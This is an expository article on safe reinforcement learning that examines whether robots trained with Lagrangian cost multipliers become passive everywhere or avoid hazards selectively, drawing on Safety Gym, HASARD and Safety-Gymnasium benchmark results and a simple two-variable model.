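# Blanket passivity in reinforcement learning agents trained with Lagrangian cost penalties

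## How a cost multiplier trains an agent to avoid hazards

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to teach an agent a task by trial and error while keeping it away from specified hazards. In a standard exercise, a small simulated robot moves on a floor with a goal and several marked zones. The robot earns reward for reaching the goal and incurs a separate cost whenever it enters a zone. The training program multiplies that cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The designer hopes the robot will learn to drive around the zones. A robot that instead learns to stay where it is does very well on the safety measure because it never enters a zone, but it never reaches the goal either.

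Why would a penalty on a few zones make a robot less active everywhere, and does the inactivity fade with more training? If it persists, has the robot become generally cautious, or is it just doing less?

### The constrained problem

An agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in the agent's current situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. The *return* is the task reward the agent collects over an episode, excluding penalties, and J_R(π) is the average return of a policy π. The *cost* is a separate signal that counts contacts with listed hazards, and J_C(π) is its average per episode. The designer sets a *cost limit*, d, which is the highest average cost per episode she will accept.

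The formal name for this setting is a constrained Markov decision process. The ordinary, unconstrained kind consists of states, actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained kind adds one or more cost functions, each with its limit. With a single cost, the problem is:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit is usually well above zero. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time in contact with hazards and stay within the limit. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system safer in any useful sense. On that view, a robot that gives up its task to lower its cost from 25 to 0 achieves nothing the designer wanted.

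The limit applies to the average across episodes. A policy that stays out of hazard zones for 24 episodes and then spends 625 steps of the twenty-fifth inside them also meets the limit, because it averages exactly 25 steps per episode.

### Turning the limit into a price

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number and have no slot for a side condition. The usual way around this is to fold the condition into the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

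L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the *multiplier*, and it works like a price: each unit of cost above the limit takes λ units off the objective. Training pushes the policy toward a higher L and pushes λ (never below zero) toward a lower L. The second half looks perverse at first, but follow it through. When cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so L falls if λ goes up. When cost is under the limit, L falls if λ goes down. That gives the update rule:

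λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. Say that η is 0.01 and the limit is 25. An average cost of 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35, and an average cost of 5 lowers it by 0.20. The "max" stops the multiplier from going negative, which would amount to paying the agent for touching hazards.

When λ is held fixed, the term λd is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. The problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a merged reward, the task reward minus λ times the cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) explains. Any off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent. But the merged reward doesn't show how the agent kept its cost down. Taking a detour around a hazard zone and standing still avoid the same amount of cost, so only the task reward distinguishes them.

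### One training cycle of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is the most common method in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a general-purpose algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, keeping each new policy close to the previous one. The Lagrangian version repeats the following cycle.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. For their simpler robots Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes, and ten million steps overall, which comes to roughly 330 cycles.
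2. For each action in the batch, the program estimates two *advantages*. The reward advantage, A_R, is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average behavior from the same state. The cost advantage, A_C, is the same comparison for cost.
3. The program changes the policy so that actions with a high A_R − λA_C become more likely and actions with a low one become less likely.
4. The program compares the batch's average cost with d and updates λ by the rule above.

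Suppose an action moves the robot toward a goal but close to a zone, with A_R = 0.5 and A_C = 0.3. At λ = 1, the combined score is 0.2 and the action gains probability. At λ = 2, the score is −0.1 and the action loses probability, even though only λ has changed.

Steps 3 and 4 are supposed to run at different speeds. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes the policy as changing on a fast time-scale and the multiplier on a slow one, so that the policy has more or less adapted to one multiplier value before the next arrives. The convergence proofs rely on this separation. In practice, both change in every cycle, and the policy can lag behind the multiplier.

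In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) also interpret the multiplier as a kind of memory. If it starts at zero and never returns there, its value is η times the running total of every past excess and shortfall. Its current value therefore depends on everything the agent has done since the start of training, including things it no longer does.

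The update leaves λ unchanged only when average cost equals the limit, or when λ is already zero and average cost is at or below the limit. This condition is called *complementary slackness*, and it holds at any solution of the constrained problem that the Lagrangian method can converge to. If the limit constrains the agent, the agent incurs as much cost as the limit allows. Otherwise, λ is zero and the agent receives no penalty for hazards.

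The robot that stays put has a cost of 0 under a limit of 25, so λ drops by 25η every cycle. If nothing else changes, λ eventually reaches zero. After that, only return counts, and standing still is a poor policy. So if the robot is motionless while λ is still positive, training is either unfinished or stuck, and it has not solved the problem the designer posed.

### What the zero duality gap guarantees

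Adjusting λ may not find the best policy within the cost limit, even in principle. For any λ, the highest achievable value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the best return available within the limit. The *dual problem* is to choose the λ that makes this upper bound as tight as possible, and the *duality gap* is the difference between the tightest bound and the best return. When return is a complicated non-concave function of the policy, as it is here, there is usually no reason to expect the gap to be zero.

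Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap here is zero, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. In a task with stationary hazards, staying still is such a policy for a robot that starts outside them. The proof describes each policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in those shares, and any blend of two policies' shares is itself the occupation measure of some single policy. The problem is therefore a linear program, which is known to have no duality gap under these conditions.

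If any policy reaches goals at an average cost of 25 or less, the constrained optimum earns at least as much return as that policy. In theory, then, using a multiplier does not have to produce blanket passivity like the motionless robot's.

But the theorem assumes that the Lagrangian is maximized exactly, over all possible policies, at each λ. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues have a weaker version, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to the network's approximation error. Their bound on this gap also grows with the multiplier, so the guarantee is loosest when the penalty is heaviest. They also concede that most policy networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, which falls short of what the theorem assumes.

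In the paper's experiment, an agent in a grid world crosses to a goal by one of two bridges, and a constraint requires it to stay off the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. With exact maximization, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, it closed more slowly and only approximately, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. With a very coarse policy, the agent failed to learn a successful route. The experiment is a favorable case because each step away from the goal also took away one point of reward, which penalized idling from the start, and many tasks have no such penalty.

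Knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to find the right policy, because several policies can tie for the maximum at that multiplier, and some of them may be useless. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third region. If either required region has a weight above 1, the best response is to stay in the one with the larger weight forever. If both weights are below 1, the agent visits the third region as often as the rules allow and falls short on at least one requirement. If both weights equal exactly 1, every policy scores the same. The duality gap is zero in this example, but no fixed pair of weights singles out the desired policy.

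Uncertainty about the environment can also reopen the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the gap is positive unless that probability is known exactly.

### The test environments

Most of the evidence on passivity comes from two families of simulated tasks. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built, has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. In *Goal* tasks the robot drives to one target after another, in *Button* tasks it presses the lit button, and in *Push* tasks it pushes a box onto a target. The reward includes a bonus for progress toward the target, so a robot that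 stands still earns almost nothing but loses nothing.

Hazards in Safety Gym include circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, and the layout changes at random every episode. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many packed closely together. The level 1 Goal tasks also contain a vase that the robot can hit at no cost, which makes it an *unlisted hazard*, something plausibly harmful that the cost signal leaves out. The successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium, keeps the same kinds of navigation task and adds others, such as velocity tasks, in which simulated walkers must limit their speed.

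Remedy Rush is a task in HASARD, a benchmark built on the engine of the video game Doom (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025). The agent sees only a first-person image and walks around an area full of items for up to a minute of game time. Each health item gives a reward of 1, 3 or 6, depending on its type, and each harmful item adds 1 to the cost. Level 1 has 30 of the smallest health items and 40 harmful items, while level 3 has 10 and 80. On levels 2 and 3 the lights periodically go out, and the agent can't see the items unless it has found night-vision goggles. Tomilin and colleagues list standing still in the dark as one reasonable strategy.

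### Why not just fix the penalty?

A designer could skip the multiplier updates and subtract a constant penalty for each contact. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. They add that a constant that gives good behavior at the end of training does not enforce the limit during training.

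Remedy Rush shows how narrow the target can be. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on level 1 with four fixed penalties per harmful item:

| Fixed penalty | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 eliminated the return. The floor is covered in both health items and harmful ones, so an agent that picks up neither is probably hardly walking, though this is an inference because the table records only return and cost. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, since the benchmark's main results give a return of 28.21 for the same task at a penalty of 1. But in Precipice Plunge, another HASARD task, where the agent climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for fall damage, the same doubling barely changed the return (203 against 197).

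If the ideal multiplier were known in advance, a fixed penalty would give the same optimum as the constrained problem, but that value is hard to find. Spoor and colleagues trained agents at 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks to map the trade-off, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. An adaptive multiplier spares the designer this search, because she only sets the cost limit d, which has a plain meaning, and the update rule adjusts the multiplier. In HASARD's version of PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier starts at zero, so the agent first learns with no penalty, and the multiplier rises only once cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier can then swing above and below the value that would hold cost at d, and the policy trains with whatever the multiplier is at the time.

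## What counts as blanket passivity, and how to measure it

Most trained agents are harder to classify than a robot that never moves, because they stay partly active and can lose return for different reasons. *Blanket passivity* is a fall in movement, exploration and task effort everywhere, including where no listed hazard is near. *Selective avoidance* is a fall in contacts with listed hazards while the agent stays active elsewhere. Both definitions compare the agent with one that had the same training without the penalty.

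Near a hazard, a passive robot and an avoiding robot may act the same way, for example by slowing down or turning back. They differ in open space, where only the passive robot holds back. An agent can show both tendencies, so it is usually useful to measure how much of its lost activity depends on nearby hazards.

### Detours, slow zones and speed limits

Imagine three robots that each reach four goals in the time an unconstrained robot needs for five:

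- The detouring robot drives five meters to a goal that is four meters away, at full speed.
- The careful robot takes the direct route but halves its speed near hazards. A quarter of the route runs near hazards, so each trip takes 1.25 times as long.
- The sluggish robot takes the direct route at 80% of normal speed.

All three earn about 80% of the unconstrained return, but only the sluggish robot is passive. Measuring total distance traveled would distinguish the detouring robot, which travels as far as it would unconstrained, but the careful robot and the sluggish robot would both travel 80% as far. Telling those two apart requires measuring their speed far from hazards.

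A robot that slows only near hazards is harder to classify when hazards are dense. In Safety Gym's level 2 tasks, such a robot may never be far from a hazard, so it may slow down everywhere. Classifying it under the definition then requires testing the same robot on a floor with fewer hazards. The dark rooms in Remedy Rush raise a similar problem, because an agent that can't see the items can't know whether a harmful one is near. Standing still in the dark is selective if the agent starts moving again when the lights return.

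In a velocity task, the hazard is excessive speed rather than a place, so being "near the hazard" means moving at close to the speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewards simulated walkers for moving forward and computes the cost from their speed, so slowing down is the intended response. A selective agent runs just under the limit, while a passive one moves far more slowly or stands still.

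Across six velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less return than unconstrained PPO. For the simulated cheetah, return fell from 7,014 to 3,025 and cost from 933 to 0. The cheetah was still far from passive, because a return of 3,025 takes a lot of running. It left its whole cost allowance of 25 unused, so it could perhaps have run a little faster.

### The Safety Gym benchmark of 2019

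The original Safety Gym benchmark is the standard reference for how much a cost multiplier reduces return. Ray and colleagues trained agents in all 18 environments that contain hazards, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds per environment. They divided each agent's final return by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment and averaged the results, so a score of 1 means that the penalty did not reduce return.

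PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 overall, with 0.354 on level 1 and 0.126 on the hazard-dense level 2. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO, did somewhat better on level 1 (0.509) but hardly better on level 2 (0.153). PPO-Lagrangian's results also varied by robot. It kept 0.348 of the return with Point, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo, which lowered the overall average.

The agents kept their costs roughly within the limit of 25. Ray and colleagues measured how far each agent's final cost exceeded that limit, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's excess, and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.026. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the scores don't show the best each algorithm could do. They also note that the Lagrangian agents found policies with worthwhile returns in several of the Point environments.

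*CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark with eight environments, reports a similarly good safety record. PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to stay within every cost bound on levels 2 and 3. But the benchmark counts an agent as safe if its cost is below 25, so a motionless robot would count as safe wherever standing still incurs no cost. The benchmark also counts the environments in which each algorithm earned the most reward among the safe algorithms. That count is more informative here because a motionless robot would rarely earn the most.

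### A misleading pair of numbers

Ray and colleagues report a normalized cost rate of 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian, alongside the return of 0.24. From these two numbers, the agents seem to have reduced return and cost by about the same proportion, as if each had run the unconstrained policy a quarter of the time and stood still for the rest.

The two numbers describe different periods, so that reading is wrong. The return is measured at the end of training. The cost rate is the sum of all costs since the first step of training, divided by the number of steps, so it includes every collision from before the agent learned to avoid hazards. Ray and colleagues chose it because they wanted to know how much harm an agent does while it learns.

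A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose unconstrained PPO incurs a cost of 100 per episode throughout training, while a constrained agent incurs 100 per episode for the first fifth of training and 25 after that. The constrained agent's cost rate is 0.40 of PPO's, and its final cost is 0.25 of PPO's. If its final return is 0.35 of PPO's, it looks worse than an agent that idles part of the time when judged by cost rate, but better when judged by final cost.

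### Other reasons for a low return

Even when return and cost are measured over the same period, a low return doesn't prove passivity. Unconstrained PPO gets some of its return by driving straight through hazards, and any agent that respects the limit has to give up some of that return. If a crowded floor has no good detours, even the best policy within the limit would score well below 1. Nobody knows the best achievable return in these environments, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.126 on level 2 was avoidable.

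*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) gives tentative evidence that a lot of it is avoidable. The paper introduces a method called CUP and tests it on the older Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds. In PointButton1, the level 1 Button task with the Point robot, CUP had a return of 19.52 at a cost of 26.67, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 4.74 at a cost of 30.37. If a robot can press that many buttons at that cost, the hazards don't explain PPO-Lagrangian's poor return. But when Ji and colleagues ran CUP on the successor version of the task, its return was only 4.70 at a cost of 31.39. They had changed the robots' physics, so the two results don't contradict each other outright, but I would not rely on the higher return because CUP's inventors reported it.

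An agent can also move a great deal and still earn nothing. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists four methods that add a safety variable to the agent's observations. On PointButton1, all four had negative average returns, between −1.36 and −3.13. A robot that stands still earns about zero in this task, so these robots must on balance have moved away from the buttons they were supposed to press. In a more extreme case, Spoor and colleagues' four-legged Ant walker averaged a return of −2,602 at a cost of 0.52 under one fixed multiplier. The task rewards forward motion, and a motionless robot has no obvious way to lose thousands of points. The standard deviation across seeds was 6,697, so a few runs with very low returns probably account for the average.

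### The mixture line

Return and cost together are more informative than return alone, provided there is something to compare them with. The simplest comparison is with a designer who doesn't train an avoiding agent at all. At the start of each episode she flips a weighted coin. With probability p she runs the unconstrained policy, which has an average return R_free and an average cost C_free. Otherwise she runs the *idle policy*, which does nothing useful and has an average return R_idle and an average cost C_idle. Her averages are:

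R = p·R_free + (1 − p)·R_idle

C = p·C_free + (1 − p)·C_idle

Both change in proportion to p, so as p goes from 0 to 1 the points (C, R) trace a straight line from the idle policy to the unconstrained one. Solving the second equation for p and substituting it into the first gives the return on this *mixture line* at any cost C:

R_mix(C) = R_idle + (R_free − R_idle) × (C − C_idle) / (C_free − C_idle)

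If idling earns no return and incurs no cost, this reduces to R_mix(C) = C × R_free / C_free, so halving the cost also halves the return.

The designer's coin flip satisfies the cost limit because the limit applies to the average over episodes. The best policy within any limit therefore earns at least as much as the mixture line. A policy well above the line must earn more return per contact than the unconstrained policy, which requires some selective avoidance. A policy on or below the line does no better than idling in some episodes and running the unconstrained policy in the rest.

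A robot that slows down uniformly can fall below the line. If it follows the unconstrained robot's routes at half speed, it covers half the distance in an episode and earns about half the return. It also crosses about half as many hazard zones, but each crossing takes twice as many steps. Because cost is counted in steps, its total cost hardly changes, whereas the coin would have halved both return and cost. To lower its cost, a slow robot has to stop in a safe place or change its route.

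Comparing a policy with the line shows whether it does better than idling part of the time, but we can only infer how the robot moves. A robot that detours skillfully could lie above the line even if it also drives slowly in open space, and one that rushes about clumsily could lie on it without ever standing still.

### Where the trained agents lie

The best data for this comparison come from the March 2026 revision of Spoor and colleagues' paper. Besides the sweep over 25 fixed multipliers, they tested three ways of setting the multiplier at each of two cost limits. They ran every setting with ten seeds on each of four navigation tasks and four velocity-limit tasks, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. They averaged both return and cost over the last 5% of training, which avoids the mismatch in the Safety Gym numbers.

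Their smallest fixed multiplier is 0.1, so the unconstrained end of the line has to come from other sources. For unconstrained PPO on PointGoal1, OmniSafe reports a return of 25.44 at a cost of 55.72, and Ji and colleagues report 26.32 at 48.20. On PointButton1, OmniSafe reports 27.03 at 152.48, and Ji and colleagues report 26.10 at 151.38. Ji and colleagues also report a return of 54.57 at a cost of 202.54 on PointCircle1, where a robot earns reward by following a circle and incurs cost by crossing a boundary.

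The table shows Spoor and colleagues' results for multipliers updated by the standard gradient rule. The last column is an approximate calculation from those PPO results, not a figure from any of the papers, and it assumes that idling has zero return and zero cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost | Return | Return on the mixture line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 19.94 | 41.80 | 5.4 |
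| PointCircle1 | 10 | 9.61 | 42.43 | 2.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 25.52 | 22.83 | 11.7–13.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 9.06 | 6.62 | 4.1–4.9 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 26.73 | 5.59 | 4.6–4.7 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 7.78 | 0.47 | 1.3–1.4 |

On PointCircle1, the agents earned many times the return on the line, and tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 did not reduce their return. A robot can follow most of the circle without crossing the boundary, so it can earn plenty of reward safely. A cost multiplier alone is therefore not enough to cause passivity.

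The PointGoal1 agents at a limit of 25 also clearly show selective avoidance, keeping almost 90% of the unconstrained return at about half the cost. The PPO figures are noisy (OmniSafe's cost of 55.72 has a standard deviation of 35.55) and come from shorter training, but a better baseline probably wouldn't change this conclusion. For these agents to fall to the line, unconstrained PPO would have to earn its return of about 26 at a cost of only 29.

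Tightening the limit to 10 cut the return on the same task from 22.83 to 6.62. That is still above the mixture line, but the standard deviation across seeds is 3.12, so some individual runs may well lie below it. A stricter comparison uses a mixture based on the policies trained at a limit of 25 instead of the unconstrained policy. Running those policies in 36% of episodes and idling in the rest would give a return of about 8.1 at the same cost of 9.06, slightly better than the agents trained at the tight limit. The pattern is the same with fixed multipliers, which gave a return of 5.80 at a cost of 8.49, compared with about 7.9 for the corresponding mixture. Both shortfalls are small relative to the spread between seeds, but they suggest that training at the tight limit reduced the return more than was necessary to meet it.

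On PointButton1, the agents earned barely more than the line at a limit of 25, and only about a third of the line's return at a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues' sweep over fixed multipliers fits this. They plot the best return found at each cost, which they call the empirical Pareto frontier. On PointCircle1 the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, while on PointButton1 the slope stays roughly the same throughout. They take this to mean that the limit on PointButton1 is about equally restrictive across the range of costs. A mixture of working and idling would also produce a nearly straight frontier, although the plots can't show whether the agents were idling.

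Spoor and colleagues chose a fixed multiplier for each of the two limits, and moving from the smaller to the larger eliminated almost all the return but prevented fewer than three contacts per episode. Their training code rescales the gradients so that reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, which gives reward a share of 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.33, reward had 19% of the weight, and the PointButton1 agents earned 3.79 at a cost of 14.11. At λ = 7.95, it had 11%, and they earned 0.28 at a cost of 11.39. Spoor and colleagues call the first result anomalous, because they had chosen that multiplier to give a cost of about 25, and they attribute it to the smoothing of their curves, so the exact size of the drop in return is doubtful.

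They also tested a PID-controlled multiplier, which generally responds to the current excess cost and its trend as well as the running total, but they switched off the trend term. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, this method's return was 22.34, more than three times that of the gradient rule, but its cost was 27.47, which exceeded the limit. Comparing the two methods at the same nominal limit would make the gradient-trained agents look passive next to agents that were violating it.

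The line is little help for two kinds of task. On PointPush1, the gradient-trained agents earned a reward of 4.38 at a cost of 25.35, while Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO earned only 0.82 at a cost of 57.80. A constrained agent can't be better at the task than the best unconstrained one, so that baseline must have been undertrained and can't serve as an endpoint. In velocity tasks, a walker just below the speed limit incurs no cost, so almost any competent walker lands far above the line. Raising the cost limit sixteenfold didn't increase the one-legged Hopper's reward, which stayed at 1,683 while its cost rose from 24.54 to 357.75.

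### Does standing still cost nothing?

The line for PointButton1 depends on the assumption that an idle robot incurs no cost. This assumption is safe enough in Goal tasks, because the eight hazard areas listed in *Safe CoR* (2024) do not move. Consistent with this, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 1.01 at a cost of exactly 0 with the Ant robot on the level 2 Goal task.

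The Button task has five hazard areas and four moving obstacles, which can run into a robot that is standing still. The published tables don't include a motionless robot, so the evidence on the cost of idling is indirect, and it is mixed. One of the OmniSafe agents with a negative return on PointButton1 had an average cost of only 2.14. In Ji and colleagues' Button tasks, some four-legged robots with almost no return had costs of 1 or less. A robot can therefore do nothing useful there and incur almost no cost, but it may have to move to a safer spot first. The robot with the negative return certainly moved, and one that stays where it starts could have a higher cost.

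The difference matters for the agents trained at a limit of 10. If an idle agent incurs more than about 5 contacts per episode, the mixture line shifts far enough that their return of 0.47 is no longer below it. If it incurs about 8, the limit allows hardly any work, and a return near zero is close to optimal. The agents would then be inactive because the designer set a limit that active agents cannot meet. The uncertainty matters less at a limit of 25, since a higher idle contact count only moves those agents further above the line.

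A few hundred episodes with the robot's motors switched off would settle the question.

### Measuring movement itself

All of these comparisons are attempts to infer the robot's movement from two totals per episode. The simulator computes the robot's position and velocity at every step, so researchers could record its movement directly.

Distance traveled per episode is the easiest measure. It would detect a robot that stops, but a robot circling in one safe corner would score as very active. Area visited, measured by dividing the floor into a grid and counting the different squares the robot enters, would be low for both. Neither measure separates the careful robot from the sluggish one. That requires measuring speed as a function of distance from the nearest hazard.

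Let v_pen(x) be the average speed of the penalized robot when the nearest hazard is x meters away, and v_free(x) the same for a robot trained without the penalty. The ratio v_pen(x)/v_free(x) distinguishes the two definitions. The robot slows only near hazards if the ratio is low for small x and close to 1 for large x, and it is passive if the ratio is low at every distance. If researchers report the whole curve, they don't have to choose one distance that counts as "near".

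A crowded floor would give few readings at large x. Testing the trained robot on an emptier floor would give more, with the hazards grouped in one corner so that its sensors still detect something familiar. Safety Gym's environment builder lets users restrict where each kind of object appears, so this needs no new software. If the robot still moves slowly across the empty part, it has learned something broader than avoiding hazards.

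Some papers already publish data that could help measure blanket passivity. *ROSARL* (2023) plots sample routes of trained robots, including Lagrangian ones, in a harder version of PointGoal1. It counts a run as a failure if the robot touches a hazard or takes more than 1,000 steps to reach the goal. Counting collisions and timeouts separately would be a simple first check, because passive robots should run out of time far more often than they collide. Tomilin and colleagues publish heatmaps of where their HASARD agents walk, which come closer to a measure of area visited.

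Distance traveled would also be a better denominator for harm. Counting contacts per meter, both with listed hazards and with unpenalized objects such as the vase, would show whether a robot moves more carefully or only moves less.

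## Why a penalty on hazards can suppress all movement

A robot penalized for touching hazards can lower its cost by steering around them or by moving less. Steering is usually the better policy because it preserves more of the return. But training starts with an unskilled policy and changes it in small steps, and an unskilled robot can often improve its score faster by moving less.

### A model with two variables

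The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. An agent moves a fraction p of the time. While moving, it avoids a fraction q of the hazards it would otherwise touch, so q measures its skill. Its average return and cost are:

J_R = pR(1 − aq)

J_C = pC(1 − q)

R and C are the return and cost of an agent that always moves and never avoids hazards. The constant a is the fraction of return an agent loses by avoiding every hazard, for example because detours take time. Let R = 20, C = 50 and a = 0.2, with a cost limit of d = 10.

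The agent can meet the limit by moving a fifth of the time and avoiding no hazards (p = 0.2, q = 0), which earns a return of 4, exactly on the mixture line. It can also meet the limit by moving all the time and avoiding 80% of hazards (p = 1, q = 0.8), which earns a return of 16.8. Both policies have a cost of 10.

Training changes p and q in the direction that increases the Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d). Its derivatives are:

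∂L/∂p = R(1 − aq) − λC(1 − q)

∂L/∂q = p(λC − aR)

As long as the agent moves at all, it benefits from learning to avoid hazards once λ exceeds aR/C, which is 0.08. It benefits from moving less once λ exceeds its return per contact, R(1 − aq) / (C(1 − q)), which for an unskilled agent is 20/50, or 0.4. Between 0.08 and 0.4, the penalty works as the designer intended, and the unskilled agent benefits from both moving more and avoiding more hazards. Above 0.4, it still benefits from avoiding more hazards, but it also benefits from moving less.

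Skill raises the multiplier at which stopping pays:

| Fraction of hazards avoided (q) | Return if always moving | Cost if always moving | Moving less pays above λ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 25 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 10 | 1.68 |
| 0.95 | 16.2 | 2.5 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | never |

The model is linear in p for a given q, and in q for a given p, so a fixed multiplier pushes each variable to an end of its range. At λ = 0.3, both go to 1, and the agent gets a return of 16 with no contacts. At λ = 0.05, q goes to 0 and the cost is 50. In a real task, some hazards are easier to avoid than others, so a fixed multiplier can produce behavior between these extremes.

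At exactly λ = 0.08, an agent that always moves gets the same score for every value of q, including the q = 0.8 that the designer wants. This multiplier could hold cost at the limit, and it is a fifth of the value at which an unskilled agent gains by stopping. In this example, the penalty suppresses movement only if the multiplier overshoots 0.08 by a wide margin.

The margin is smaller when detours lose more reward. If a is 0.9 instead of 0.2, avoidance is only worthwhile above λ = 0.36, and the best avoiding policy within the limit earns 5.6, not much more than the 4 from moving less. The number of contacts a task produces also matters. Unconstrained PPO earns roughly 0.5 points of return per contact on PointGoal1 but only about 0.17 on PointButton1, so an unskilled agent should start to benefit from stopping at a much lower λ in the Button task. This comparison is rough because many training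 programs normalize their advantages, which changes the units of λ.

### Stopping before learning to steer

The derivative for avoidance, p(λC − aR), is proportional to p, so an agent that moves half as much gets half as strong a push toward avoiding hazards. An agent that has stopped gets no push, and because it no longer encounters hazards, it gathers no experience of how to avoid them.

When λ is above 0.4, an unskilled agent therefore starts to move less while it is still learning to steer. If its skill grows quickly enough, its return per contact rises above λ and it speeds up again. Otherwise, it stops moving before its return per contact exceeds λ.

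We can work out which happens by fixing λ and letting p and q change at rates equal to their derivatives. Starting from q = 0, the equations combine into p″ = (λC − aR)²p, so p is the sum of a growing exponential and a shrinking one. The agent recovers if the growing part is positive, which requires its initial activity to exceed:

p* = (λC − R) / (λC − aR)

At λ = 0.5, p* is 0.24, so an agent that starts out moving a quarter of the time barely recovers. p* rises to 0.65 at λ = 1 and 0.83 at λ = 2.

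These figures assume that training changes p and q equally fast. If the agent learns avoidance at a quarter of the speed, p* doubles. At λ = 1, p* is then 1.3, which p cannot reach, so even an agent that starts out moving all the time will stop. In practice, the multiplier would fall once the agent's cost dropped below the limit, and the agent might start moving again.

Under this model, it seems risky to start training with a high multiplier, before the agent has any skill. Ji and colleagues similarly write that a higher initial multiplier makes exploration safer but may impede task completion. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), which trains a robot arm to avoid disturbing nearby objects, calls the initial value crucial to performance, citing earlier work. Both are remarks about tuning, not measurements of how much the robots moved.

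Results on Remedy Rush also suggest that agents can miss a better policy this way in practice. The agent trained at a fixed penalty of 2 earned no return. The agent trained at 0.5 earned a return of 57.04 with a cost of 23.06, so under a penalty of 2 it would have scored 57.04 − 2 × 23.06 = 10.92, compared with about zero for the inactive agent.

An agent can also lose return without becoming safer. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports that on PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian achieved a return of 21.78 at a cost of 22.0, while a version with a PID-controlled multiplier achieved only 6.36 at a cost of 25.1.

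### Why slowing down could be easier to learn

The outcome in the model depends heavily on whether the agent is quicker to learn to slow down than to steer. There are plausible reasons to expect this in a deep network, but they are conjectures.

One reason involves credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. PPO-Lagrangian usually spreads the cost of a contact over the actions that preceded it, with a smaller share for earlier actions. In the PPO-Lagrangian baseline from *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026), the share is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 with each step back. An action ten steps before a collision therefore receives 54% as much of the cost as the action at the collision, and one twenty steps before receives 29%.

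A *cost critic*, a network that predicts future cost from the agent's current situation, is supposed to correct for this. If it already predicts a collision when the robot is heading for a vase, the cost isn't attributed to a harmless turn made afterward. Early in training it can't yet make this prediction, so every action leading up to a collision appears to add to the cost.

Many of these mistakes cancel out over a large number of episodes. If hazards are scattered at random, a left turn precedes a collision about as often as a right turn does. But a moving robot collides more often than a stationary one, so the association between motion and cost does not cancel out. The critic can learn that association from very little data, but it needs more to predict cost from the distance and direction of each hazard. Until it can make those predictions, the penalty discourages motion in general.

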